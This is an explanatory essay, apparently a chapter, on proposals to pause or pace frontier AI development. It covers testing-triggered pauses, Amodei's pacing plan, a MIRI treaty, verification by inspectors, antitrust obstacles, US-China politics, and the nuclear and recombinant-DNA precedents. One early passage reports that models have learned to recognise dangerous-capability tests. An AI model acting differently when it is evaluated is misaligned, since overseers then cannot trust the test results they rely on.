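In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, published a scheme that Felstead calls the most developed proposal for a pause. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop developing similar models. Researchers would then investigate and reduce the danger, and developers would resume once they met agreed safety thresholds.

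Having a failed test start the pause solves the problem of who goes first. It also ties the pause to a particular danger, so the pause might last only weeks. But this approach relies on tests that have become less trustworthy since 2023, as models have learned to recognize them. Developers would also have a reason not to test thoroughly, because a failure would stop their best model and make them unpopular with everyone else.

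*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by AI company employees in July 2026, asked for a more preliminary step. It called on the US government to help build the tools for slowing down in case that became necessary. It didn't ask for a pause, name a capability that should trigger one, or commit the signatories' employers to anything. The statement came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and by the next day more than 1,200 employees had signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

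Sinofsky's complaint that the companies "could just stop" therefore misses part of their request. A company that can stop by itself still needs help to verify whether a Chinese competitor has stopped. The request was modest and addressed the right problem. Its weakness is that people can support building verification tools without ever agreeing to use them.

Amodei's September plan has three steps, and only the first is unconditional. In that step, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as its employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. The Indian Express reports that they would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would check whether the company follows its stated training and safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to this step.

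In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, the companies might limit the computing power used in training, the kind of training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Under one possible rule, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could develop it further.

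In the third step, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei would start with narrow ones, such as mandatory testing of powerful models before release and a ban on AI help with biological weapons. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might come later. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

Amodei rejects a halt and proposes conditional pacing instead, but the logic is the same. The company takes the easy step alone and makes the harder ones depend on others. In his November essay he turned the plan into an outline for American legislation, with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. A law would cover companies that refused to cooperate voluntarily.

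The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a treaty. Its *Summary* (2026) starts from the view that if anybody builds superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. On that view, a voluntary agreement among a few companies is no use. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips, limit the size of training runs, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI.

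The drafters think this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that new capabilities or training methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. The world would also give up better models, possibly for decades, including some that would have been harmless and some that would have helped cure diseases. Some computer science research would become illegal. These losses are easily justified for someone who shares MIRI's estimate of the danger, but at a risk of 10% they are much harder to justify to people alive today.

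In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

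Such a law is almost an ideal conditional pause for a company, because it stops every American competitor on the same day and the government enforces it. But the country would still be pausing unilaterally, so the displacement objection applies again, with China as the rival. Unless the law produced an agreement with Beijing, it could safely last only as long as the American lead.

### What inspectors could see

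Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. The data centers that house them are enormous and use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors therefore have something physical to look for, as they do with nuclear weapons. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws on arms control agreements for this reason, but acknowledges that it is difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

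| What they would check | How | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Makers' sales records and site visits | Smuggled chips, and chips a country makes in secret |
| Large data centers | Satellite images and electricity use | What the chips inside are doing |
| How owners use the chips | Monitoring devices and inspectors on site | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| What a company's staff are doing | Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers | Projects at organizations that admit no evaluators |
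| Research on better algorithms | Interviews and whistleblowers | Most of it |

A small project is much harder to find than a large one. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, would use about as much electricity as 100 American homes. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the cluster would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about nine and a half months.

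That wouldn't be a disaster by itself, because the limit is so low that the resulting model would be weaker than many that people already use. A cheat would have to far exceed the limit to build anything new. But better algorithms reduce this safety margin. If researchers learned to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, the hidden cluster could train it in a month.

A long pause has to restrict algorithmic research too, as Christiano proposes. Inspectors would find this restriction the hardest to check, because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips. Laws and whistleblowers would discourage large organized efforts, and most scientists would probably obey a ban, but nobody could be sure that a government wasn't running a secret program with thirty skilled researchers.

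Embedded evaluators could see much of this research inside the companies that admit them. They could report, for example, that a company had stopped its large training runs but its agents were still testing new training methods every night. That makes a pause among the leading American companies fairly easy to verify, provided the evaluators are independent and allowed to publish what they find. But evaluators inside these companies could not see what Chinese or American military laboratories are doing.

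The longer a pause lasts, the better the inspections have to be. During a one-year pause, watching the big data centers might be enough, because a hidden project that started far behind would be unlikely to overtake the frontier. Over twenty years, chips and algorithms could improve so much that watching data centers would be almost useless.

### Is it legal for competitors to agree to stop?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, under the *rule of reason*. But they treat some agreements, including those between competitors to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. A promise by four AI companies to stop developing new products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

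Safety may not be a defense even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the market, but he thinks a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against the risk.

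In his analysis of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the legal risk depends heavily on the design. If each company decides for itself whether to pause after a failed test, there is no agreement and little legal danger, but also no assurance that anyone will stop. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. A middle version, in which each company signs a separate contract with an auditor who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another's work. But the features that make a pause trustworthy, such as notification, inspection and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

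On 18 September 2026 four consumers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements, not leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and Lehane confirmed that the three leading companies had been working together for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

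According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down but object to a private agreement that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They are in effect asking each company to pause alone, and the displacement objection applies most strongly to that kind of pause.

Competition officials have mostly been unsympathetic to the request for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He stressed that this was his personal opinion. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow cooperation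 on safety, and offered to meet any frontier lab with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, agreed that legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains why these assurances are limited. In 2014 the two agencies said that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks, and sharing news of a dangerous model or a new attack is similar. An agreement about how fast to develop AI or when to release it is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, but guidance only describes what the agencies will do, and consumers could still sue.

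American companies can probably test one another's models and exchange warnings now, but a binding agreement to stop needs government help. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He also considers it the least likely in the near term.

### The cartel charge

Some critics think the legal obstacle exists for good reason. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would let the leading companies cut their huge spending on new models without fear that a competitor would overtake them. It adds that new rules would burden small companies more than large ones, and that limits agreed with China would restrain the makers of cheap Chinese models. The magazine compares the plan with the railroad cartels that lobbied for published rates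 so that members could catch anyone who secretly offered a discount. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, similarly objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under a waiver.

The magazine is right that an agreement would let every leading company spend less. That would be attractive even if AI were perfectly safe, so the companies' enthusiasm for an agreement is poor evidence of danger. The comparison with railroads is also partly accurate, because members of a cartel and members of a safety agreement both need a way to catch cheats.

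But a limit on the most capable models restricts the leaders first. Smaller companies below the limit can keep improving and catch up, so the leaders lose the advantage that justifies their high valuations. A cartel protecting its members would let them carry on and make it hard for others to start. The magazine itself quotes Amodei as saying that "the most effective method of pacing is via regulation" covering all American frontier companies, which would take the decision away from the companies.

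This reply works for some pause designs but not others. If Congress set a capability limit and an independent body decided when to lift it, the leading companies would have little control over how it affected competition. If the companies privately set the limit, wrote expensive testing rules for everybody and chose the evaluators, the critics would be right to call the arrangement a cartel, even if its members sincerely believed AI could cause human extinction.

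The choice of evaluators is already in dispute. The American Conservative notes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. A rival company or foreign government asked to rely on METR's reports would want evaluators from elsewhere as well, even though these ties don't show that the reports are biased.

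In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and believes regulation can change what companies find profitable. He objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the man proposing it runs the leading company. His criticism supports a public pause with outside enforcement rather than continued racing.

### Washington and Beijing

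President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. Alberto reports that Trump called the claim that AI would take over the world a "HOAX" and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers of safeguards. Each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put a committee of its board in charge. The executives also agreed that their companies would meet regularly to set standards.

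Trump's "super intelligence" accord doesn't commit anyone to slow down under any condition. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it isn't legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. The signatories declared that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is almost the opposite of a conditional pause. But regular meetings and outside auditors would be useful if the companies later wanted to agree to such a pause, and the text allows for the possibility that the safeguards will become law.

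Chinese state media were hostile as well. China Daily compared the proposed agreement to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and keep China out of global governance. State newspapers are a fair guide to what China's leaders want the public to hear, but they don't show what its negotiators would accept in private.

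The two governments did make some limited progress. Around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that the president had turned down broader cooperation despite the progress at the summit. A hotline might prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but neither government would learn from it whether the other was training a more capable model.

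The Chinese newspapers had a real grievance, since Amodei wants to negotiate with China and hold it back at the same time. The Indian Express reports that he supports limits on exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers, and measures to stop Chinese companies from cheaply copying American models. He argues that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

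There is a sensible case for export controls. A larger lead lets American companies slow down for longer without being overtaken, and a government that is falling behind may be more eager for a mutual pause. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for inspections.

But the controls also make an agreement harder to reach. A Chinese leader has little reason to accept a pause that he expects to lock in second place. The more Washington restricts foreign chips, the more China gains by making its own, and outsiders will find those harder to count. In the 2013 model of the race, greater enmity makes every team take more risks. Three to five years is also a long time for someone who worries about what a swarm of agents could do within 6 to 12 months.

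The United States could instead offer China chips in exchange for inspections, for example by selling a fixed number of monitored chips for data centers that admit inspectors. China would get computing power it can't easily buy now, and the United States would learn how China used it. Neither government has proposed this, and it would fail if the Chinese military could divert the chips. But it would at least give China a reason to cooperate even if it doesn't share American fears about extinction.

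### The nuclear test moratorium

Rival powers have agreed to a conditional halt before. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if others did. The United States and Britain carried on. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when treaty negotiations would begin, if the Soviet Union did too. The Soviet Union conducted two more tests in early November, and then all three countries stopped.

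They never signed an agreement. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and two days later it exploded a bomb. Over about two months it conducted more than 50 tests, including the largest explosion humans have ever produced. The United States resumed underground testing within weeks but wasn't ready for a new series of atmospheric tests until the following April.

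The halt in nuclear testing lasted almost three years with no inspectors and no treaty, then collapsed suddenly. The side that had prepared to resume gained a temporary advantage. But the negotiations eventually led to the 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where the two sides could detect them. Underground tests remained legal because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, and small explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes.

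AI resembles this case in several ways. A few rivals that distrusted one another stopped because the others had, while another outside the arrangement carried on. Weapons laboratories kept working on new designs during the moratorium, just as AI companies could keep improving their algorithms between training runs.

The differences between pausing nuclear tests and pausing AI mostly make an AI pause harder. Scientists could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of miles away, but a training run produces no blast or fallout to detect. Both superpowers also had enough bombs to deter an attack, so neither could win the Cold War by testing in secret for six months. Companies and governments that expect superintelligence to be decisive will be much more afraid that others will cheat. If AI follows the same pattern as nuclear testing, a voluntary pause might hold for a while,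 and negotiators should use that time to turn it into an agreement that covers at least the large, visible training runs.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new genes for antibiotic resistance, or genes from viruses that cause tumors, might escape and infect people, though the danger was hypothetical and nobody had been harmed.

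Scientists complied, and in February 1975 about 140 of them met with some lawyers and journalists at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the experiments could resume under precautions that matched the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, but they continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as evidence accumulated that the original fears had been exaggerated. Scientists later used recombinant DNA to make synthetic insulin and many other medicines.

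This is the most encouraging precedent for a conditional safety pause. The people doing the work raised the alarm themselves, stopped before an accident, and started again months later, when they had a credible plan. It also counts against the fear that researchers who stop will discredit themselves if the danger turns out to be small.

But that pause was much easier to arrange. The scientists had identified specific experiments that worried them, and could keep doing the rest of their research. They could test how well a weakened strain survived, and a laboratory could contain it without worrying that it would plan an escape. Most researchers depended on public money, so a funding agency could enforce the rules by withholding grants. No company had hundreds of billions of dollars invested in continuing, and nobody thought that the first country to splice a particular gene would dominate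 the world.

Berg himself pointed out one of these differences in Nature in 2008. He recalled that most of the scientists in the 1970s had worked at public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies that put commercial considerations first. AI researchers are in the same position as those successors. Over a thousand of them have signed a letter asking for the means to slow down, but they can't stop the experiments just by agreeing among themselves, as Berg and his colleagues could, because their employers decide.
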